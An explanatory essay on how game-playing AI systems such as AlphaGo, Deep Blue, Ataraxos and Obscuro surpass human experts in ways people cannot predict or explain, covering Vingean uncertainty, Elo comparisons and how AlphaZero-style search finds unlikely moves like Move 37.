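# Why advanced AI may outdo people at games and at shaping physical things in ways they cannot follow

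## What does it mean to say that people cannot follow a machine's solution?

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game, by four games to one. Professionals who analysed the first two games thought Lee was ahead until play turned against him later on, but they may have been wrong about that from the start.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent, so a good player can usually judge who is ahead by looking at the territory. AlphaGo chose moves to raise its estimated chance of winning rather than its lead in territory, even if that meant winning by only half a point. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, suspected that the chances of its opponent, Lee Sedol, had been shrinking steadily while the board still looked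 even to people.

Machines have also designed antenna shapes, chip layouts, proteins and physics experiments that work better than the human versions but look wrong to leading experts. These experts often say they cannot follow the solution. The phrase can refer to several different failures, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

### The machinery

Most of the recent systems rest on neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A network takes in numbers that describe the input, such as which stones are on which points of the board, then multiplies and adds them using a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, to produce an answer. A computer, rather than a person, sets the weights during training by repeatedly comparing the network's output with a target and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

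The targets can come from people. For example, one component of an early AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves in a large database of human games. Targets can also come from trial and error. In reinforcement learning, actions that lead to more reward become more likely. In a game, the reward is the result, and the most convenient opponent is the program itself, which is why many game programs improve by playing against themselves, a method called self-play.

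Two kinds of network matter for games. A policy network takes a position and gives each possible move a probability of being chosen, perhaps 0.4 for one move, 0.25 for another and close to zero for most. A value network takes a position and estimates the expected result, such as a 62 per cent chance of winning. Looking ahead is a separate job called search, which means working through possible continuations, or candidate designs, before choosing one. The policy network narrows the search to promising moves, and the value network scores the positions it reaches. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used search but had no neural network. Its engineers wrote a formula for what makes a chess position good, and the machine applied it to about 200 million positions a second.

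"Superhuman" means better than the best human at a stated task under stated conditions, not better at everything or free of mistakes. The label is beyond dispute in chess, but *Superhuman isn't well specified* points out that it is much less clear for other work, such as reading chest X-rays for pneumonia.

### Four ways of not following

People who say they cannot follow a machine's solution may mean that they would never have predicted it, which was the first reaction to AlphaGo's Move 37. They may mean that they cannot see why it works, even with the solution in front of them. They may see why it works this time but be unable to state a rule that others could use next time. Or they may be unable to trace how the machine reached it, that is, to say which calculation, on which numbers, made it choose this move over the others.

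Each of these can happen without the rest. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport cannot predict the turns, but would understand any of them after a glance at a map. A club player who replays a grandmaster's queen sacrifice may see that it forces checkmate but not know when to try one. When a neural network recaptures a piece, as any beginner would, people can predict the move, explain the reason for it and teach the rule, but they cannot say how the network's weights produced it. Deep Blue was nearly the reverse, since its engineers could in principle have printed out every step of a calculation, but the printout would have explained nothing to a chess player.

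Not following a solution is different from not knowing whether it works. An engineer can measure whether an antenna picks up a signal without knowing why its wire has to bend the way it does. Conversely, many inventions have failed even though they made complete sense to their inventors.

### Predicting the win but not the move

The best-developed argument concerns prediction, and it began as a problem in fiction. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the idea and told him that nobody else could write that story either. To work out what a much cleverer character would do, the author would have to be just as clever.

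Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), applies the point to chess. If you could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position, you could play those moves against Kasparov and be as strong as Deep Blue. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted its moves that precisely. They gave up that ability when they set out to build something that played better than they did.

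They still knew how the machine chose its moves. It searched for positions that scored well by a formula they had written to favour winning, so they could expect it to win without knowing how. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, where people become less sure of a capable agent's next action but more sure of the eventual outcome.

A person can forecast the result of a solution without being able to predict its steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a weak player watching Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. For both sides, the watcher can only guess the best move a weak player can find. Believing that Kasparov is better doesn't change these guesses, but it does lead the watcher to expect him to win. In Yudkowsky's other example, a visitor can forecast that a friend will drive them to the airport only if they know that the friend wants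 to get there, plans well enough to do it, and knows the city. If any of these is missing, the visitor can't count on arriving.

The Arbital entry tests the idea with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. Even a weak player can give well-calibrated probabilities. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which Deep Blue will choose, you give each 5 per cent, and over many such positions the moves you rated at 5 per cent are played 5 per cent of the time. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using your probabilities. Your beliefs about the next move are now the same for both opponents, but you still expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

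A surprising move can also improve or worsen your prospects, depending on which program plays it. Suppose you thought *x* was the likeliest move and gave *z* a 1 per cent chance. Deep Blue plays the move with the highest expected value, EU, by its own calculation, so if it plays *z*, then EU(*z*) > EU(*y*) for every other legal move *y*, including *x*. Perhaps *x* was worse than you thought. But *z* had to beat all the other moves as well, so the likelier explanation is that *z* is much better than you thought, and your prospects have become worse. If RandomBlue plays *z*, you learn nothing about how good *z* is. RandomBlue has chosen, at random, a move that you had reason to think poor, so your prospects have improved.

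The forecasts can differ like this only because you have not worked out every possible game. Someone who had would assign a probability of 1 to Deep Blue's actual move, so the lottery would draw that move every time and RandomBlue would be identical to Deep Blue. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the same explanation for Stockfish 17, a current chess program, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The rules of chess determine everything that follows from a move, but neither a person nor Stockfish can see all of it. When a stronger player makes a move that surprises you, you learn something about the consequences you had not seen.

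### The air conditioner in the eleventh century

The Deep Blue argument is compatible with a person understanding each move a second after seeing it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* goes further, defining an agent as cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its options in their minds, so that it may do things they never considered. In the strong form, the agent also knows facts that people lack and can use them to find solutions that people would not recognise as solutions even if they saw them in advance.

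The standard illustration is an eleventh-century householder who wants a cooler house. A proposal to run river water over a nearby surface would make sense to this person, and evaporating the water might too, by analogy with sweat. A sketch of an air conditioner would not make sense unless someone ran the machine or explained it. The householder does not know that compressing a gas heats it and letting it expand cools it, so they would see no reason in the sketch to expect cold air. Extra thinking power would not help much. Yudkowsky imagines people in the eleventh century with enough of it to go through a vast number of random proposals. They would eventually reach the air conditioner and reject it as a meaningless diagram.

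Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo showed this strong form on a small scale, because professionals could not see that some of its moves were powerful even after it had played them. That stretches the idea somewhat, because a Go professional knows every rule of Go and lacks only knowledge of the consequences, which enough calculation would supply. The householder lacks a fact about gases. Reasoning from eleventh-century knowledge is unlikely to produce that fact, so somebody has to do experiments. This difference hardly matters during the match, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to understand the solution later, since one can study a Go position for years without needing any new facts about the world.

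A machine can outdo people in ways they cannot follow only if there are better solutions left to find. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* treats this as the key premise, and calls a domain rich if more computing power would still improve on the best solution so far.

Tic-tac-toe fails the test. The game is so small that a child can learn to play it perfectly, and against that child a perfect program can only draw. Its play is optimal, meaning that no player could do better, but it is not superhuman, as Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* notes. The Deep Blue argument breaks down here because its conclusion depended on the programmers being weaker than the machine. If you already play as well as the program, you may well be able to predict it. Even then you might not manage it every time, because every opening move in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw with correct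 play and the program might pick one at random. But you would understand whichever it picked. (Perfect play is not always so transparent, and some perfect chess endgames have no explanation that anyone has found.)

A domain can also be difficult without being rich. In guessing the combination of a lock, for example, one answer is right and all the others are equally worthless. Wrong guesses give no clue about how close they are, so a cleverer searcher has no advantage.

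The sources do not quite agree on whether chess is a rich domain. *Rich domain* sets two conditions: people cannot search the space of strategies for all the best ones, because it is too large and irregular, and the known workings of the domain do not let them easily rule things out. Chess clearly meets the first condition but hardly meets the second, since its rules let people rule out, for example, a bishop ever landing on a square of the other colour. Yudkowsky accordingly says in *Logical game* that chess as a set of bare rules is not rich, but chess in the real world is, because there a player can bribe or drug the opponent. Whether machines would have the same kind of advantage in that larger world is a separate dispute. The argument about Deep Blue needs only the first condition, while the air conditioner example relates to the second, because it is surprising only to people who did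 not know about the workings of the world it relies on.

### Running the program by hand

A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that Deep Blue is a program, so a patient person could presumably predict its every move by carrying out its instructions on paper.

In principle, a person could follow a machine's solution by doing its calculations by hand. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), repeats the old observation that a person with paper and pencil could execute any program. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) begins by quoting Alan Turing, who said machines often surprised him largely because he had not done enough calculation. But doing all the calculation by hand would take far too long. At one position a second, a person would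 need more than six years to cover what Deep Blue covered in one second, and over a thousand years for a move on which it spent three minutes. The Arbital entry says only that people cannot predict the moves "without machine aid", which leaves open that they could with a computer's help.

Given a thousand years per move, the person with the paper really would play as well as Deep Blue. This does not refute the argument either, but it does show that this sort of unpredictability depends on who is looking and how much time they have. Abram Demski's *Vingean agency* makes the same point about the kind of agency that an observer sees in a more capable agent, which vanishes once the observer becomes the more capable of the two. This has happened with Deep Blue, whose errors anyone with a modern chess program can now find.

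Doing the machine's calculations by hand also overcomes only some of the ways people fail to follow it. A person who did them could predict the move and would have a complete, enormous record of how the machine reached it. But they would still have no reason that a chess player would accept and no rule to teach.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) tried to turn the chess argument into a general theorem. He distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability and incomprehensibility, and his proof concerns only unpredictability. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

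This proves at most that nobody can predict all of the decisions. Somebody might still predict nearly all of them, and Yampolskiy allows that statistical analysis could do better than chance. The middle step is also doubtful. Anyone with a second copy of the program and a fast enough computer could announce its decisions in advance without being any smarter, because the copy would find the answers for them.

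Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour (except trivial properties, which all programs have or none do). Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same mathematics, and CSER's reply to them also applies here. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas an engineer works with a particular one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved useful properties of far larger programs.

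The weakest step in Yampolskiy's argument is from the proof to his conclusion that unpredictability will forever rule out AI that is 100 per cent safe. A tic-tac-toe program that opens at random is unpredictable, but anyone can check that it never loses. People can sometimes be certain of a property that matters without knowing any of the moves in advance. Comparable guarantees may prove impossible to establish for very capable systems. CSER grants that complex programs can be hard to predict in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk. But whether such guarantees are possible is a problem of engineering and mathematics, which a proof about predicting every decision does not settle.

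### Strange moves from weaker players

A machine that is hard to predict is not necessarily skilled. RandomBlue is exactly as hard to predict as Deep Blue but plays terribly. Arbital describes a less artificial case, where a program explores a part of the search space that people find hard to think about but is still less competent overall than a person. Most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be read this way. So Yampolskiy's rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the predicted, cannot be used to measure ability.

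AlphaGo supplied a real example within days. After the second game, Yudkowsky was ready to laugh at the professionals who thought they had spotted mistakes in its play. He wrote that if you prefer one move and AlphaGo plays another, the sensible conclusion is that you misjudged one of them. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, playing strange moves that turned out not to be deep. Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay and changed his description of the program to "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of the moves that looked stupid were too good for people to understand, but a few were real mistakes.

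## How far have machines passed the best human players?

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol showed that it was the stronger player that week, but not by how much. Chess players measure such gaps with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score when they meet.

Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, use a version of this system to rank language models. They give each player a strength, γ, and the chance that player *i* beats player *j* is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). A player's rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ, so ten times the strength means 400 more points. A player who is *d* points ahead should therefore score, on average,

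1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 400 points predicts a score of 10/11, or 91 per cent. At 800 points the stronger player has a hundred times the strength and should score 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap. A player who scores a share *s* of the points is ahead by 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)) rating points. AlphaGo scored 80 per cent, which gives a lead of 241 rating points, though five games are far too few for a precise estimate.

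### Chess, Go and draughts

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½ over six games, a score that implies a rating gap of only about 58 Elo points. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. The first famous machine victory was therefore narrow, and it isn't enough on its own to call Deep Blue clearly superhuman.

The best chess programs are now far stronger than any human player. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from a leading computer list in April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network. Magnus Carlsen set the official human record of 2882 in 2014. Taken at face value, the 770-point difference means that Carlsen at his peak would score a little over one point in every hundred games against Stockfish. This estimate is rough because the computer list rates programs by their games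 against each other, and its scale is not calibrated to the human one. But nobody disputes that the programs are stronger, and *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) treats the superiority of programs like Stockfish 18, the current version, as a starting point.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained entirely by self-play, was superhuman too, but its best-known chess result came against another program, Stockfish. In 1,000 games against the Stockfish of the time, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. That put it only about 50 Elo points ahead of a program that was already much stronger than any person. In Go, a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017, although weaker opponents have since found ways to beat some superhuman Go programs.

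The lead a machine can have over people is limited in draughts (checkers), as it is in tic-tac-toe. Researchers proved in 2007 that draughts is a draw if both sides play correctly.

### Poker, video games and Diplomacy

The next group of programs took on games with hidden information, most of them against good human opposition. The conditions varied a great deal.

| Program | Game | Human opponents | Result |
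|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Four professionals, 120,000 hands | Won by 0.147 big blinds (the larger forced bet) a hand |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Five professionals at a time, 10,000 hands | Won by 0.048 big blinds a hand |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | Players on the public ladder | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |
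| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 with 17 playable characters | OG, the reigning world champions | Won 2–0 |
| Cicero (2022) | Diplomacy with written negotiation | 82 players, 40 online games | Top 10% of those who played more than once |
| Diplodocus (2022) | Diplomacy without negotiation | 62 players, 200 games | Two versions came first and third by Elo |

The poker results were superhuman. Libratus beat professionals even though its designers gave them a log each evening of the cards it had held in every hand that day. Poker players normally see an opponent's cards only when a hand goes to a showdown. Noam Brown, who led the work with Tuomas Sandholm, described the logs in an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

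AlphaStar played StarCraft II at expert level. It was better than 99.8 per cent of ranked players, but the other one in 500, including the best professionals, played at its level or better. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, but in a cut-down version of the game, and two games are very little evidence. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) make the same distinction in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describing the results in chess, Go and poker as superhuman and those in StarCraft II and Dota 2 only as strong.

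Diplomacy is a board game about alliances and betrayal in Europe before the First World War. Dharna and colleagues describe two programs that play it, Cicero and Diplodocus, as superhuman. That overstates Cicero's result, since a place in the top tenth of an online league is expert level. The claim is stronger for Diplodocus, which finished above the experts in its tournament. But the expert player Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that he matched its performance for a long time in one tournament, after borrowing some of its ideas.

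### Why bluffing makes the margins smaller

Being predictable doesn't hurt a chess player whose moves are good enough, but in a game with hidden information, such as poker, it reveals what a player is holding. If someone bets heavily only with strong cards, opponents soon learn to fold, so good players must sometimes bluff and choose when to do it partly at random.

Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case. The perfect strategy is to pick each option at random a third of the time. Nobody can beat it in the long run, but it can't beat anybody either, so a child who always plays rock will break even against it. Stratego and poker are only partly like this. Zhang and Sandholm note that even a perfect player of Fog of War chess, a version with hidden pieces, can be expected to lose occasionally to an opponent who moves at random, because it will sometimes fail to guard against a threat it cannot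 see.

Luck in the deal has a similar effect. Suppose that chance alone decides half of all games and that the better player wins 99 per cent of the others. The better player's overall score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99, or 74.5 per cent. An advantage that would be worth 800 points in a game of pure skill shrinks to about 186. Even a player who won every game that chance didn't decide would score only 75 per cent, which is an advantage of 191 points.

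This is why poker matches need tens of thousands of hands, and why a 300-point lead in Stratego cannot be compared with a 300-point lead in chess. Rating gaps also no longer add up reliably. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that randomised play can make the gap between two players smaller than their results against a third player of middling strength would suggest.

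### Stratego

Stratego held out longer than almost any other classic board game. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other side's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it fights, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. (A two-player poker opponent, by comparison, holds one of at most 1,326 hands.)

Sokota and colleagues built a Stratego program called Ataraxos and tested it against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 85 per cent, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 301 points (400 × log₁₀(0.85/0.15)).

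The conditions favoured Niemeijer. The 20 games were spread over three weeks, which gave him time to prepare between them, and were played on the site where most serious online players compete, under its standard time limits. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer also received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. If the players had been equal and the games independent, a result at least this lopsided in Ataraxos's favour would occur about once in 4,000 such matches. The games weren't independent, because Niemeijer was experimenting as he went, but that is unlikely to explain a score of 15 to 1.

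Ataraxos then played 40 demonstration games against people attending the 2025 Stratego World Championship, winning 38 and losing 2. The opponents varied in skill, so these games are weaker evidence of how it compares with the very best players, but they suggest that Niemeijer was not just unusually vulnerable to its style.

DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, shows why the choice of opponents matters. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on a website, almost the same percentage as Ataraxos. But most serious players had already left that site, and those who remained didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 World Championship it won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked people who played it, including Niemeijer. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so it couldn't play Ataraxos directly.

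Ataraxos was also much cheaper to train than DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Ataraxos trained on 16 graphics processors for a week and then on four for another four days, which would cost less than $8,000. It learned from about 160 million games against itself, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

The same team also built a version for Barrage Stratego, a shorter game with eight pieces a side and a larger element of chance. It played four series of 50 games. In the first three, it chose moves straight from its policy network, without searching ahead. It beat the world's fourth-ranked player 29–17 with 4 draws, the third-ranked player 36–12 with 2 draws, and Niemeijer, who was ranked first, 26–21 with 3 draws. With search switched on, it beat Niemeijer again, 31–14 with 5 draws, a score of 67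 per cent and a lead of about 123 rating points. That lead is much smaller than in full Stratego against the same opponent, as one would expect when a single bluff can settle a short game.

Ataraxos's results in two card games are harder to interpret, because no people took part. Hanabi is a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and try to reach a joint score of 25. Teams made up only of Ataraxos players averaged between 24.41 and 24.86, depending on the number of players, and got a perfect score in 58 to 90 per cent of games. In *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese game in which two players team up against a third, Ataraxos averaged 0.199 points a deal against PerfectDou, the previous best program, and 0.350 against its predecessor, DouZero. These results are records among programs and may well be superhuman, but the experiments were not designed to test that.

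### Fog of War chess and Generals.io

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king. A player who has lost track of the opponent's pieces may have to consider millions of possible positions.

Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, first played 1,000 games against the strongest earlier program, which they had also written. It won 834, drew 33 and lost 133, a score of 85.1 per cent. It then played people with ratings between 1450 and 2006, winning 97 games and losing 3. The researchers left out another 17 games for reasons such as dropped connections or opponents who lost on purpose.

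Obscuro's main test was a 20-game match of Fog of War chess against the player ranked first on chess.com, who was rated 2318. The match took two days, so the human could study the first ten games overnight. Each side had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, because people rarely play Fog of War chess more slowly. Obscuro ran on ordinary consumer hardware and won 16 games to 4, which corresponds to a lead of 241 rating points.

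That is enough to call it superhuman at this speed, but 20 games are too few to measure its lead precisely. If the games are independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for Obscuro's true score runs from about 58 to 92 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 60 to 420 Elo points.

Another reason for caution is that the best person at a game with few players has probably not come as close to the limits of human ability as the best chess player has. Chess.com listed 19,150 active Fog of War players in April 2025, while ordinary chess has many millions of players and centuries of theory behind it.

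This applies even more to Generals.io, an online game in which players spread armies across a map they can only partly see. The program described in Straka and Schmid's *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reached first place on a two-player leaderboard of more than 5,000 people. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, an account of its development, reports that it won 199 games and lost 70 against the top two humans. That is a 74 per cent win rate, or a lead of about 181 Elo points, and because it rests on 269 games, the estimate is much firmer than those for Stratego and Fog of War chess. The project began as a master's thesis, so beating the best human at a new game no longer takes a large company.

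### Language models as players

Specialised programs set nearly all these records. Each was built or trained for one game or a small family of games. The general-purpose language models behind today's chatbots are much weaker players. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explains that they use learned patterns to narrow the choice to a few moves, somewhat as people do, instead of searching through millions of positions as Stockfish does.

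*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rated several language models on the scale that the chess site Lichess uses for human blitz players. Each model played 32 games against eight chess programs of varying strength. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730, so a typical grandmaster should take about 95 per cent of the points from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate test on 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini's move cut its expected score by at least ten percentage points about one time in nine. At that rate, it would make about four such serious mistakes in a 40-move game.

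Their own model, Queen, reached a rating of 2697, close to grandmaster level. But Queen gets its representation of the board from a Leela chess network, so its rating is weak evidence of what a general-purpose model can do unaided.

The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than these. Plomecka and colleagues ran 147,015 matches between 39 language models in ten games. The overall ratings were 424 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 356 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 313 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These ratings can't be compared with human ones, because no people played and the scale is anchored to the average of an earlier group of models. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra means that Gemini should score about 65 per cent against it.

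Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both studies, so it loosely links their rating scales. Gemini 4 Carbon is 197 points ahead of it over all ten games. If the lead in chess alone is about the same, Gemini 4 Carbon would have a Lichess rating of roughly 2400. That is well below a typical grandmaster, and nothing here puts it near Stockfish. Only games rated on a human scale could settle its actual rating.

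Language models have improved quickly at games. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash was the second-best language model at chess, according to *Game Arena* (2026). By November it ranked 23rd of 39 models across ten games.

The ten games leave out Go but include some that few people play, such as Lines of Action, in which players try to gather their pieces into one connected group, and Dark Hex, a connection game with hidden stones. Skill at one game carries over only partly to others. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in an early round, yet Opus won their matches in all the pure strategy board games except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. A general-purpose model can play a game it was not specially built for, which Stockfish cannot do, but there is no sign yet that one can beat the best human specialists at a serious strategy game without help from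 a specialised program.

### Games where people may still lead

It is hard to name a strategy game in which people are clearly ahead of every machine. Nim, in which players take turns removing matchsticks from piles, is not one, because it has a simple known formula that a few lines of ordinary code can use to play perfectly. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes research in which programs that learn from patterns fell short of perfect play at Nim, but this is a weakness of one way of training machines, not of machines in general.

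The best human players may still be ahead of machines in StarCraft II and in Diplomacy with negotiation. AlphaStar (2019) and Cicero (2022) finished below the best people at these games, and no well-known successor has closed either gap. But both programs are old enough to be poor guides to what a determined team could build now.

Kriegspiel may be the best remaining example among board games. In this form of chess, which dates from 1899, players cannot see the opponent's pieces and learn about them only from an umpire's announcements. Zhang and Sandholm report that no program has yet played it strongly. However, the research they cite is from 2005 and 2009, long before the methods behind Obscuro existed, so people's lead may last only until somebody tries again.

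## How do game programs find moves that people would not consider?

AlphaZero started with random play and had no information about chess except the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes using the same method for Go and for shogi, the Japanese form of chess. Because the program trained without human games, anything unusual about its play must come from how it trains and searches.

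### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero uses one neural network as both its policy network and its value network. The network forecasts a game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its weights start out random, so its forecasts and move probabilities are useless at first.

The program then plays against itself, and before every move it runs 800 simulations. A simulation follows one line of play from the current position, choosing a move for each side in turn, until it reaches a position the search has not visited. The network evaluates this position, and the program passes the value back along the line, updating the average for each move on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the four steps of a simulation selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

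By the end of the search, some moves have had far more visits than others. The program picks its move at random, in proportion to the visits, and carries on until the game is over. For every position in the game it then has the share of visits that each move received, π, and the final result, *z*. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity smaller:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

Here *v* is the network's forecast, *p*(*a*) is the probability it gave to move *a*, and the sum runs over all legal moves. The first part is large when the forecast was wrong, and the second is large when the network gave little probability to moves that the search favored. The full formula also adds a small penalty for large weights.

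The adjusted network guides the search in the next games, and the results of that search become the next targets. The loop works because the search usually finds a much stronger move than the network's first guess, so the network keeps learning to guess immediately what the search needed hundreds of simulations to find. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports this advantage of search over first guesses in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, and overtook Stockfish after about four hours.

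### How the search chooses where to look

Eight hundred simulations are very few for a game like chess, so a great deal depends on which moves they go to. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, give the rule that AlphaGo, AlphaZero and their relatives share. At each position, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

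- *Q* is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through this move.
- *P* is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- *n* is the number of times the search has tried the move from this position.
- *N* is the total number of visits to all the moves from this position.
- *c* is a constant that sets how much the second part counts.

*Q* is the search's estimate so far of a move's value. The rest is a bonus for each move that the network rates highly, and it shrinks as the search tries that move more often.

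Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, all to moves A and B. The network gives A a much higher probability than B, but B has done better in the search. Values run from 0 to 1, like chances of winning, and the example ignores all other moves.

| Move | *P* | *Q* | *n* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 90 | 0.30 × 10 / 91 = 0.03 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.01 × 10 / 11 = 0.01 | 0.61 |

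The next simulation goes to B, although the network gave A a probability 30 times higher. If neither average changed, B would get every remaining simulation and finish with 710 of the 800 visits. Training would then raise the network's probability for B from 1 per cent towards 89 per cent. In a real search the averages change, and B's would fall if the search found a good reply to it.

Getting B tried at all is harder. If an untried move starts level with A on value, its score overtakes A's only when 1 + *n* for A exceeds the ratio of A's probability to its own. That takes about 30 visits to A if the untried move has *P* = 0.01, but about 3,000 if it has *P* = 0.0001, so a search of 800 simulations would never try the less probable move. Grill and colleagues identify this as a weakness of the method when searches are short. AlphaZero partly overcomes it in training by adding random noise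 to the probabilities for the current position, so that it sometimes tries moves to which the network gives very low probabilities.

Longer searches depend less on the network's initial move probabilities. Grill and colleagues proved that the share of visits each move receives comes close to maximizing the average value minus a penalty for differing from those probabilities. In a long search of *N* visits, the penalty's weight shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*, so searching a hundred times as much cuts it to about a tenth.

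### Move 37

The most famous surprise in computer Go came in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. On the game's 37th move, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally against one of Lee's stones. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the other stone towards the edge, giving the opponent territory there in return for influence over the middle of the board. David Silver, who was with the DeepMind team in Seoul, said in an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues that players learn from a young age to play it only on the third or fourth line. On the fifth, it seems to give the opponent too much territory.

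Many people watching assumed there had been a mistake. Silver recalled that players wondered if the person placing AlphaGo's stones had put this one in the wrong place. A reader in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* describes the professional Michael Redmond putting the stone on his demonstration board during the broadcast and then moving it. In DeepMind's London office, Lucas Baker was explaining the game to colleagues and stopped short. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, remembers them spending the next hour or two trying to work out the plan. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

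Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead in the game. The British Go Association's report on all five games, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, named the shoulder hit as the apparent turning point. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that no experienced player would have chosen it.

DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, writing for Google just after the match, put the chance of a human playing the move at one in 10,000. Fan Hui says this figure came from AlphaGo's calculations. The policy network could produce such an estimate because it was first trained on human games.

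If the same network guided the search, Move 37 started out like an extreme version of move B. By the arithmetic above, a move with a probability of 0.0001 gets its first visit after about 3,000 visits to a favourite with a probability of 0.30. The British Go Association reports that Hassabis said AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions a second, so this might take a third of a second. After that, further visits depended on the move leading to positions that the value network rated highly.

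The figure measures how unlikely the move was according to a network trained on human games, not how good it was. Many terrible moves would have scored just as low. Hassabis gave the same estimate for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which beat AlphaGo and which the program had rated extremely unlikely. The selection rule also applies to the opponent's moves, so a search that finds a brilliant move for its own side may still explore a brilliant reply far too little.

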